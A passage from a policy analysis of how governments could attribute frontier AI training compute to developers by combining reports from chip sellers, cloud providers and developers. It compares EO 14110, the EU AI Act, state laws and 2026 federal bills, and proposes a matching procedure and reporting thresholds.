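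Providers that operate in several countries can also face contradictory orders. The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after the government struggled to obtain data that American companies stored abroad. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence work. Foreign customers may therefore worry that a reporting scheme would give a rival government information about their business. Customers in allied countries would worry less if the reports went to their own governments.

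### Costs, and customers who might leave

Checks on bank customers are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion to prevent financial crime in 2022. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the government agency that oversees them, had a proposed budget of $229 million for 2024, with about 350 staff.

A scheme for frontier AI would be much cheaper, because it would cover few customers, each spending a great deal. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or $126 million at $1.80 an hour. Spending $1 million to check such a customer would add less than 1% to the bill. This argument weakens as the threshold falls, and it would not have worked for the Commerce Department's proposed identity checks, which applied to all foreign customers.

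Collecting the data should cost little if providers use the bills and basic chip readings they already have. Interpreting the data would cost more, especially if a classifier produced dozens of false alarms that someone had to investigate. The government would also need enough staff to read the reports.

Customers might also move to countries with weaker rules. The US share of the cloud market could shrink, and the developers most worth watching might be the first to leave. Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential for this reason. They suggest that the United States and its allies could make access to advanced chips conditional on adopting similar rules, but warn that this could harm the American chip industry.

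A new form is more likely to drive away some developers than others. Anthropic's minimum payments to its three main clouds would make it hard to move its work elsewhere. A smaller developer that needs 50,000 chips for 90 days could choose a foreign neocloud before signing a contract.

Large developers could also avoid the rule by leasing their own machines. If the law applied only to cloud companies, every chip that Anthropic moved to Anthropic Direct would drop out of the reports. Heim and colleagues want the rules to also cover companies that use their own compute, so that a developer cannot avoid them by classing its work as internal.

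### Providers with an interest in the developer

Some cloud providers may have more reason than a bank normally does to help a customer hide activity from the government, because they have much closer ties to the developers they would report on. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, and its own AI laboratory does not need a cloud contract. Microsoft and Amazon also have close financial ties to the developers they supply. If a report delayed a new model, the provider might lose money along with the developer.

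Heim and colleagues warn that these relationships create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest more outside scrutiny, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and eventually making providers' licences conditional on honest reporting. Regulators could also make unannounced checks and require separate records of chip sales, to stop providers from leaving whole clusters out of their reports.

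A cloud provider that owns shares in an AI developer would still find it hard to falsify the number of chips and hours the developer used, because those figures determine what the developer pays, and auditors check the payments in both companies' accounts. Anthropic's contracts with Google, for example, are real purchases with invoices, even though Google is a shareholder. Utilisation and the classification of workloads have no such financial record, so a provider could most easily skew those parts of a report in the developer's favour.

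DeepMind is a harder case because it is part of Google. Google would have to report how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and outside customers, and outsiders would have no invoice between independent companies to check the report against. An auditor could ask for Google's logs of how it assigns machines to internal teams, which it needs to run its data centres. Those logs would also replace Epoch AI's rough estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's chips.

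## What AI developers report about themselves

A cloud provider knows what a developer rented from it, but it cannot see the developer's other contracts and has to infer what the chips were used for. The developer has the bills from all its providers, and its staff assign each job to a project, so its declaration could be the most informative record of who trained which model. Among the current laws compared below, only the European Union's requires a developer to give the authorities a figure for a model's training compute.

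### What only the developer knows

Building a model usually takes several computing jobs. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Reinforcement learning then gives it tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well, and fine-tuning adjusts it for particular uses. The developer may also use an older model to generate some of the training data. These jobs can run in different clouds, months apart, and a provider that hosts one of them has no record of the others.

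A model's total also depends on which jobs are counted, and legal definitions differ. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the largest AI developers, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A recital of the EU's AI Act adds the generation of synthetic data. The table applies both definitions to a hypothetical model.

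| Work | FLOP | Counts under the FRONTIER Act | Counts under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | not mentioned | yes |
| A failed first attempt at pretraining | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | unclear | unclear |
| Experiments with other designs | 20 × 10²⁵ | no | probably not |

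The providers' invoices would add up to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. The first two rows alone total 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold, and adding the failed attempt brings the total to 1.15 × 10²⁶, above it. A developer could honestly defend either of the last two totals, and an outsider would need its job records to see that there was a choice.

Which model a developer builds each update on can matter as much. Suppose it trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then produces three updates with 1.5 × 10²⁵ each. If each update builds on the one before, the third update has used 10.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is above the threshold. If each starts from the base model, the third has used only 7.5 × 10²⁵, although the bills are the same in both cases.

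The table's large share for experiments is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the same pattern appears at other AI laboratories. A regulator who counted all of a developer's research compute as training for its next model would therefore overstate that model's compute by at least a factor of two.

The general pattern does not help much with a particular model, however. OpenAI's final training runs probably took less than a quarter of its compute in 2025. A quarter of the 1.74 million H100e it had at the end of the year is 435,000, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week and 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 90 days. OpenAI could have used that capacity for one very large run or a dozen smaller ones, and outsiders could not tell which without its internal records.

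### The first US attempt, from 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 was in force from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Commerce Department carried it out through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models.

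In September 2024 the department proposed a regular reporting procedure in the Federal Register (2024). Any US person who conducted a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by email every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, security measures, safety test results and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer would have had 30 days to reply. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential and estimated that the thresholds covered between zero and 15 companies.

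The proposal also covered anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large computing cluster. The threshold was a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second between the machines. Reaching that peak takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or about 40,000 GB200s. A single building at Abilene with 50,000 GB200s would therefore have been large enough, and Oracle, which reportedly bought those chips, would have had to report it. OpenAI rents the capacity, and the proposal did not specify whether a tenant "comes into possession" of a cluster.

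The order required reports of each cluster's location and total capacity, but the list of questions for developers did not include where a model was trained. BIS could therefore have received one report from Oracle about a cluster in Texas and another from OpenAI about a training run, without any required information connecting them. The list was open-ended, though, so BIS could have asked developers where they trained their models.

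The proposal never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and the order behind it was revoked two months later. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Trump's order on advanced AI of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

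### What developers must file

The table compares the American attempts with the laws that followed and with the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July 2026.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Who files | Compute or cloud provider stated? | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Developer; holder of the cluster | Location and capacity of clusters; no provider | Commerce Department | Under the Defense Production Act |
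| Commerce proposal, 2024 | The same, with a higher minimum network speed for clusters | Any US person above a threshold | Only if BIS asked | BIS, in confidence | Under the Defense Production Act |
| EU AI Act | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP | The model's provider | Training compute; no cloud provider | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Neither | The public; the state's emergency office for incidents | $1 million per violation |
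| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Large developer | Neither; identity and owners | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties by revenue and spending | Developer | Neither; identity and owners | Commerce Department, the public, state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |

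In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or after the developer learns that it will. The developer must include enough information to show that the model meets this threshold. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including training compute and training time, which the Commission can request. They don't have to name a cloud company in the notice or the documentation, so the Commission could know how much compute a model used without knowing whose chips supplied it.

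California's law reveals less about compute. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on matters such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers need not disclose how much compute the model took, so publication shows only that the developer considers the model to be above 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state.

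New York will also keep a register, for which large developers will have to file a statement of who they are and who owns them. This would help officials recognise a subsidiary's name on a cloud company's customer list, which is one of the difficulties in adding up rented compute. But the register won't list models or training runs.

Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups this law, SB 315, with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. SB 315 therefore probably does not require developers to report their compute or cloud providers, though the summary does not describe its terms in detail.

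The FRONTIER Act's register closely resembles New York's. A large developer would report its names, addresses, contacts and owners, including anyone with a stake of 5% or more if the company is private. It would renew the statement every year and whenever the information changed, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed. For attribution, the register would be useful only as a directory. Officials would learn much more if the form also covered the developer's cloud providers and the total compute it rents from each.

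### From compute to revenue and spending

The executive order covered anyone who trained a large enough model. Newer laws and bills keep a compute threshold but reserve most duties for companies that are also rich. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, measured over the previous 36 months and including a developer's affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
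|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | Report on each released model; report serious incidents |
| Large | above $50 million | at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Baker Botts does not mention any duty to report compute.

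The change makes sense because accountants already check a company's revenue and spending, while a count of FLOP depends on choices like those in the first table. A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, so the department could not keep covering developers if better methods let them build equally dangerous models with less compute.

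But revenue and spending thresholds remove some developers whose compute is hard to trace. Consider three hypothetical companies, and suppose that "very large" in Anthropic's framework means roughly 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Developer | Executive Order 14110 | EU notice, if it offers the model there | California's full duties | FRONTIER Act register | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year and trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
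| Start-up with $20 million in revenue that rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days (1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Company with $10 billion in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | no | yes | no | no | no |

The first company is plausible. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, calls this case the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before selling a product. The FRONTIER Act closes the loophole only partly, though the essay praises it for doing so. The lowest tier has no minimum revenue, but the large tier requires both tests, so a laboratory with no revenue would escape registration, audits and reports on internal use however much it spent. Anthropic's version requires only one test and would cover such a laboratory.

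The start-up is the more serious problem for attribution. Its training run would be too small for most cloud companies to name the start-up in their accounts, and the FRONTIER Act would not put it on the register either. It would have to publish a report on the model only if it made the model available to others. The government would not hear of the run from the developer unless a serious incident occurred.

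Almost any of these tests would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI labs of Google, Meta and SpaceX. The essay puts the FRONTIER Act's top tier at roughly five companies. They are the same five developers whose compute outsiders can already estimate, so a register of names would add little for them, and their compute would still go unreported.

Accounting choices also affect which developers a revenue test covers. A smaller developer with $600 million in sales through clouds would report $600 million in revenue if it booked customers' whole payments, as Anthropic does, but $120 million if it booked only a 20% share, as OpenAI used to. Only the first figure is above California's $500 million threshold, although the developer used the same amount of compute in both cases.

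The FRONTIER Act's spending test is better protected, since it counts money spent on AI development however the company treats it in its accounts. But it still depends on information that only the developer has. Development, training, security and evaluation count, while the cost of answering customers' requests is not on the list, so a developer has to divide its cloud bill between the two. For Anthropic, the division would not change the result. Its cloud and infrastructure costs from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026 came to about $18 billion, if press reports for 2024 and 2025 are right. At least 66% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If the share was similar in earlier years, Anthropic spent about $12 billion on these over the two and a half years, already above the $10 billion threshold before counting salaries. A company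 closer to the threshold could choose the division that gave the result it wanted.

One bill measures compute in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a system, covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The compute that $100 million buys depends on the price:

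| Price per H100e-hour | Compute for $100 million, at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| $1.34 (Epoch AI's assumption for Meta's contracts in late 2025) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| $1.80 | 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| $4.50 (Google's rental from SpaceX in 2026) | 0.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The threshold in FLOP therefore varies more than threefold across prices that companies have recently paid or analysts have assumed. A developer with its own chips has no cloud bill, so it would also have to estimate what its training would have cost at another company's prices.

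### The federal bills in December 2026

No federal bill on frontier developers had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Instead, the sponsors disagreed over a revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Trahan's new version, which lacked Obernolte's formal support, as one of three serious proposals under consideration on 4 December.

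The original bill would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing a Politico report, says Trahan was also adding disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models. Such duties could reveal more of a developer's experiments, because much of the work of building models with AI happens there. Whether they would cover the compute used for those experiments depends on the wording.

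The other two proposals could reveal more. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, and the centre would need to know how much a developer was using to enforce a limit on it. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so each application would at least name the developer and the model.

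Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency information about a model's training before releasing it, MeriTalk reports. That information could include compute and cloud providers if the regulations specified them.

None of these bills is likely to keep its present form. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, so Trahan's version has better prospects than the July text, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

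### Where self-reporting can fail

The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to make knowingly inaccurate statements about the subjects their public reports must cover. Training compute is not one of those subjects, so a false compute figure in such a report would probably not break this rule. The bill also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable when made, and most disputes over compute would concern reasonable choices about what to count. Developers that the bill classes as very large would have to open their records and systems to outside assessors, who would report at least every six months. But the assessors would judge how well a company manages severe risks, and they would need a specific instruction to check its compute.

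Penalties may also be too small to matter. A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $10,000 every eight seconds. The company spent the equivalent of the general penalty, $1 million per violation per day, about every 13 minutes. The EU's fines are much larger. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was roughly $16 billion, would be about $480 million.

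**Late reports.** The 2024 proposal covered developers' plans for the next six months, but only through quarterly notices. If a developer filed on 15 April and decided the next day to start a 90-day run, its next notice would be due on 15 July, the day the run ended. BIS would then have sent its questions, and the answers could have arrived in mid-August. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that first qualifies as large has 90 days to register, long enough to finish the same run. The EU gives developers two weeks from when they know a model will pass the threshold. For a planned run of 10²⁶ FLOP, they normally know before training begins.

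Some developers may not know they are covered, or may deny it. Suppose a company downloads a model that someone else trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the result a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act's definition. The company may have no way to know how much compute the original training used. It is also unclear whether the company would count as the frontier developer, since it performed less than a fifth of the computation.

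The 2024 survey avoided part of this problem because officials chose whom to ask, but that works only for developers they already know about. Under the proposed quarterly notices, a developer that had reported once would have had to keep reporting, or confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report, so officials would have noticed if it stopped. They would not have noticed a company that never filed. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department decide which models are covered, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That would make denial harder for known developers, but the department would need evidence that a model exists before it could classify it. Cloud providers' records are the obvious source of that evidence.

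The Commerce proposal applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese developer with no American subsidiary would not have had to report, even if it had trained a model on rented chips. The EU instead requires foreign developers to notify the Commission if they offer a covered model in the European Union, and generally to appoint a representative there. A foreign developer that offers its model only at home has neither obligation.

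The FRONTIER Act's wording is broad enough to cover a foreign company whose model Americans use. But it would be hard to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States, and a developer that wanted to hide a run would have little reason to report it. For these developers, the chip sellers and cloud providers that do business in the United States are likely to hold the only records that American officials can demand.

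## Combining reports from sellers, clouds and developers

Chip sellers, cloud providers and developers each hold records of a different part of the chain from chip to model. The table compares them as reporting points, places where a government could require information.

| | Chip sellers and sites | Cloud providers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the report identifies | Buyer, chip model and quantity; a site's location and power | Customer, chips and hours | Models, projects and total compute across all suppliers |
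| Earliest useful report | Months before the chips run | When a customer signs a contract | Before a planned training run |
| Best check on it | Shipping records, revenue, power draw | Invoices and the customer's payments | Cloud providers' reports, internal job logs |
| Who would report | A few chip designers, plus server makers, distributors and many resellers | Four hyperscalers and dozens of smaller clouds | At most about 15 companies, on the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate |
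| What stays hidden | Tenants and their work | The customer's other clouds, its own machines and the model it is training | Anything the developer leaves out, and developers that do not file |

The earliest records contain the least information about who uses the chips. When a seller ships a server, the buyer may not have chosen a tenant yet. A developer can describe a training run before it starts, but nobody else can confirm the plan.

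Many companies besides Nvidia sell its chips. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from server makers or from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers as a diffuse network of smaller firms around the world. Even if Nvidia reported every chip it sold, officials would need records from many other companies to follow each chip to a data centre.

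### Five test cases

OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several clouds, and sellers' records would list most of those chips under the clouds' names. Each cloud could report its own share, and officials could compare the sum with the developer's declaration. A developer might still try to stay below a reporting threshold by moving a job from cloud to cloud. For example, it could train a model on 50,000 H100s for 30 days at each of three providers in turn. At 40% utilisation, each provider would supply about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the threshold of 10²⁶ in the revoked Executive Order 14110. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track a customer's rate of computation as well as the total. The same number of chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, so a rule based on the rate could require each provider to report the customer as soon as the job began.

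Officials would depend on Google's own report of how it divides its chips to attribute compute to Google DeepMind, which uses its parent's data centres. Broadcom could help confirm Google's total by reporting the TPUs it ships, and declarations from cloud customers such as Anthropic would help check the part they rent. But if Google moved 100,000 H100e from DeepMind's entry to its advertising entry, the total would not change, and matching the reports would not reveal the error.

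Officials would need Google's internal logs, or information from its staff, to find such an error. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists researchers, engineers and cluster managers among the employees who would know about an undeclared use of a known cluster. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people are involved in the concealment and how loyal they are.

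Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, a rival developer. Sales and site records link the cluster to SpaceX, and SpaceX's list of tenants links it to Anthropic. SpaceX is not mainly a cloud company, so a law would have to define a provider by what it rents out. Reports would also need to account for when a rental began. If a report for the first half of 2026 named only the tenant on 30 June, it would credit Anthropic with 276,000 H100e for the whole period, although Anthropic did not rent the site until May.

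Suppose a Chinese developer rents 5,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre through a reseller in Singapore. The seller knows the data centre, the data centre knows the reseller, and only the reseller knows the developer. The US remote-access rule pressures each of them to pass the developer's name up the chain. Katten advises data centres to write contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and allow audits, but a dishonest reseller can still hide the developer's name. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that companies use software to search corporate filings for hidden owners, though it can miss them if its data are incomplete or out of date.

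A developer that files nothing is easy to find if it rents from a cloud that reports its tenants, because officials would see a large tenant with no matching declaration. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could catch the omission earlier by asking for proof that a customer has notified the government, before giving that customer enough compute for a reportable run.

Compute is difficult to attribute when a developer buys chips through resellers and installs them in its own building. The history of nuclear inspections suggests that officials should not look only where companies tell them to. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspections of particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. For data centres, such information could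 include infrared images, since Ansari notes that they can reveal an undeclared site by its heat. Builders, suppliers and finance staff may also know about a hidden site.

Visiting a building may not establish what hardware is there either. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men put non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of the equipment they had shipped, and that one impersonated a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

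### The matching procedure

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declarations of compute use are true and checking that no use goes undeclared. The second task requires accounting for every known data centre and searching for hidden ones. They write about international agreements, but the same logic works within one country. Officials could match reports in five steps.

1. **List the large clusters.** Officials combine sales, shipping and site records into a list of buildings, with the number and type of chips in each. Shipping records add up everything a site has ever received, so officials have to subtract chips that have since moved. They can use power draw to check the result.
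2. **Identify the tenants.** Each provider names its large tenants and their ultimate parent companies. For each tenant it gives the site, the chips and the start and end dates, and it names any company from which it rents the capacity itself. Companies that use their own chips list themselves.
3. **Add up by developer.** Officials group subsidiaries under one parent, convert the chips to H100e and remove capacity that more than one company has reported.
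4. **Compare with the declaration.** Each developer lists its compute by supplier, so that officials can compare individual contracts as well as totals.
5. **Investigate the remainder.** This includes clusters with no known user, tenants with no declaration, and declared capacity that no provider has reported.

Software could do much of the comparison. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up an online platform for exporters' reports on their customers. The platform would compare the reports with export licences and shipping records, then flag missing reports, duplicates and mismatches such as a report on the wrong building. BIS staff would review the flagged cases. A similar system could compare providers' lists of tenants with developers' declarations.

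### A hypothetical example

Suppose three providers report that they supply the same developer with 120,000, 80,000 and 50,000 H100e. The developer declares 230,000, which is 20,000 less than the providers' total.

| Provider | Reported for this developer | Rented from another provider |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120,000 | none |
| B | 80,000 | 20,000, from A |
| C | 50,000 | none |
| Total reported | 250,000 | |
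| Capacity that both A and B reported | −20,000 | |
| Corrected total | 230,000 | |

Provider A owns 20,000 chips that it rents to provider B, which supplies them to the developer. A knew who the final user was, and both providers included the chips in their reports. An official who added the reports together would overstate the developer's compute by about 9%.

The gap could also arise if A and B supplied separate chips and the developer left 20,000 of them out of its declaration. All four totals would be the same. To tell the two situations apart, the official needs the site, dates and supplier for each block of chips. If B rented the 20,000 chips from A, A should also have invoices to B for them. The difference matters because 20,000 H100s could complete a training run above the old US threshold within half a year.

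The totals can match exactly and still be wrong. Suppose A and B did report the same chips, but the developer also rents 20,000 H100e from a fourth provider, and neither the developer nor that provider reports it. The corrected total would still equal the declaration, although the developer has 250,000 H100e. Only the list of clusters from the first step could reveal the fourth provider, as a site whose chips have no known user.

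Small gaps between the reports are inevitable, since companies may count chips on different days or leave out machines under repair. Officials could decide which gaps to pursue by working out how much computation the missing chips could perform. About 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a smaller number could not complete a run of that size by themselves within a year.

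### Lessons from tax enforcement

Heim and colleagues compare checks on compute to selective tax audits. A tax agency does not need to examine every return closely, but it needs enough information to know which ones to audit when something looks suspicious.

The IRS, the US tax agency, relies mainly on algorithms that predict which people have under-reported their tax, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). It also uses simple rules that flag returns automatically and, less often, tips and other third-party information. Budget cuts reduced the number of returns its staff could examine, and the share of individual returns audited fell from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016. For people earning between $1 million and $5 million, it fell from about 8% to 2.2%.

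These figures count audits, so they are only indirect evidence that reports go unread, and they do not measure how much third-party information improves accuracy. But they show that an agency can keep receiving returns while losing much of its ability to check them. A compute register could have the same problem if the law funded a database but not investigators.

*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) suggests another limit, using a theoretical model of a tax agency that sorts firms into classes based on data they provide and concentrates its audits on the classes where they recover the most. If the data are truthful, the agency collects more tax for the same budget. But if firms report strategically, it has to spend some of the budget checking the data, which can end up having no enforcement value. In the model, firms in classes exempt from audits also all report the lowest possible profit.

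AI developers could respond in a similar way. If officials examined only developers that declared a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with a model near that threshold would have a reason to choose a definition of training compute that put it just below. Provider reports would weaken this incentive, because officials could choose which developers to examine based on how much capacity they rent, which is harder to misstate. The tax model contains no data on AI companies, so it cannot show how large the effect would be.

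### How many reports a threshold would produce

Whether officials could read all the reports depends mainly on the threshold. The limited supply of chips puts an upper limit on the number of large users. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five largest American developers used 6.1 million of them. The other 9.9 million could supply at most 198 users with 50,000 each. The table repeats this calculation for lower thresholds and adds the five developers to the count.

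| Threshold per user | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation | Maximum number of users worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100e | about 2 months | about 200 |
| 8,000 H100e | 1 year | about 1,240 |
| 758 H100e (the remote-access rule's licensing line) | more than 10 years | about 13,000 |

The real numbers must be much lower, since some users have far more compute than the threshold and others far less. A few dozen officials could probably handle a scheme with a threshold of 8,000 H100e, but a threshold of 758 H100e could produce a backlog. Providers could file more reports than there are users, because a developer that rents from six clouds appears in six reports.

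A fixed threshold would cover more users each year. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and if it triples again, the maximum number of users at 8,000 H100e would rise to about 3,700. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that thresholds for checking compute users could follow a known quantity, such as the amount of compute produced each year. This would keep the number of reports stable, but the threshold would soon be too high for its original purpose. If it tripled to 24,000 H100e, a developer just below it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months without being reported. Egan and Heim favour regular reviews of the threshold, but officials would still have to choose between more reports and larger unreported runs.

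### Who would hold the data

Heim and colleagues propose putting a central authority for AI risks in the US Commerce Department. The department already includes BIS, which deals with chip companies, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards. BIS has the most relevant experience but limited capacity. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close its resource gap.

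It is also unclear how independently BIS could run the scheme. BIS described the remote-access rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Accredited private auditors could hold the detailed records instead and send the government only the discrepancies. Fewer officials would then see commercial secrets. But a provider that chose and paid its own auditor could look for a lenient one, so the government would have to assign auditors or check a sample of their work.

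Matching the reports requires only names, parent companies, chip counts, sites and dates, regardless of who holds the data. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep more detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case required them. Such records could also help officials find out who developed or ran a system responsible for an accident.

A developer's list of jobs is more sensitive because it could reveal research plans. The developer could keep the list private and give officials only a hash of it every six months. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and in practice any change to the document produces a different code. Baker and colleagues suggest using hashes to check that a company makes the same claims to its employees as to inspectors. If officials later investigated the developer, they could recalculate the hash from the job list and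 confirm that nobody had edited the list since, though this would not prove that the list was accurate in the first place.

Egan and Heim also recommend that the government publish guidance on what antitrust law allows providers to share with one another. Providers would need less of this guidance if they reported only to a public body.

### Matching records across borders

An American cloud company with a data centre in Norway might have to report the same tenant to both governments. If the two governments exchanged totals, they could count the tenant's chips twice, as providers A and B did in the example. They could avoid this by agreeing on an identification number for each site and exchanging reports by site.

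Tracing chips abroad without another government's help is much harder. US export law applies to foreign resellers, and BIS can impose civil penalties on them, but criminal cases may require extradition. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without a formal agreement between the two governments, because officials would need the company's records and perhaps an on-site inspection. Malaysia's planned disclosure of chip imports and power use, which The Vanguard USA reported in November, would therefore be useful to US officials mainly if Malaysia shared the figures with them.

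The remote-access rule would not provide the totals needed for matching, because it is meant to identify only customers from restricted countries. To account for all the compute its own developers use, a government would have to ask other governments for reports from their cloud providers, or require the developers to declare what they rent abroad.

### The smallest sufficient scheme

A government could cover most of the five test cases with two new duties. Twice a year, companies that rent out AI chips would report every tenant with more than 8,000 H100e, including the details needed for matching. Developers above the same threshold would declare how much compute they use from each supplier and from their own machines. Sellers would not file regular reports, but officials could request their records to check the list of clusters.

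Combining the reports would work for developers that rent from several clouds or from a rival, and it would expose a start-up that rents a large cluster and files no report. Officials would also get a figure for DeepMind's compute, though Google would supply most of the evidence. The method would be weakest for a foreign developer that rents abroad through an intermediary, where officials would still depend on the remote-access rule or on other governments.

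The strongest argument for this scheme is that providers could take the figures straight from their bills. Reporting chips instead of FLOP also avoids disputes about utilisation. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 16 known supply relationships, so a small team could match all their contracts by hand.

A developer could still rent 7,000 H100e from each of five clouds, 35,000 in total, without any of them reporting it. Providers could close most of this gap by reporting tenants above a lower level, such as 2,000 H100e, and officials could then investigate only developers whose combined total exceeded 8,000. This would increase the number of reports without adding many investigations.

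### The case against a new duty

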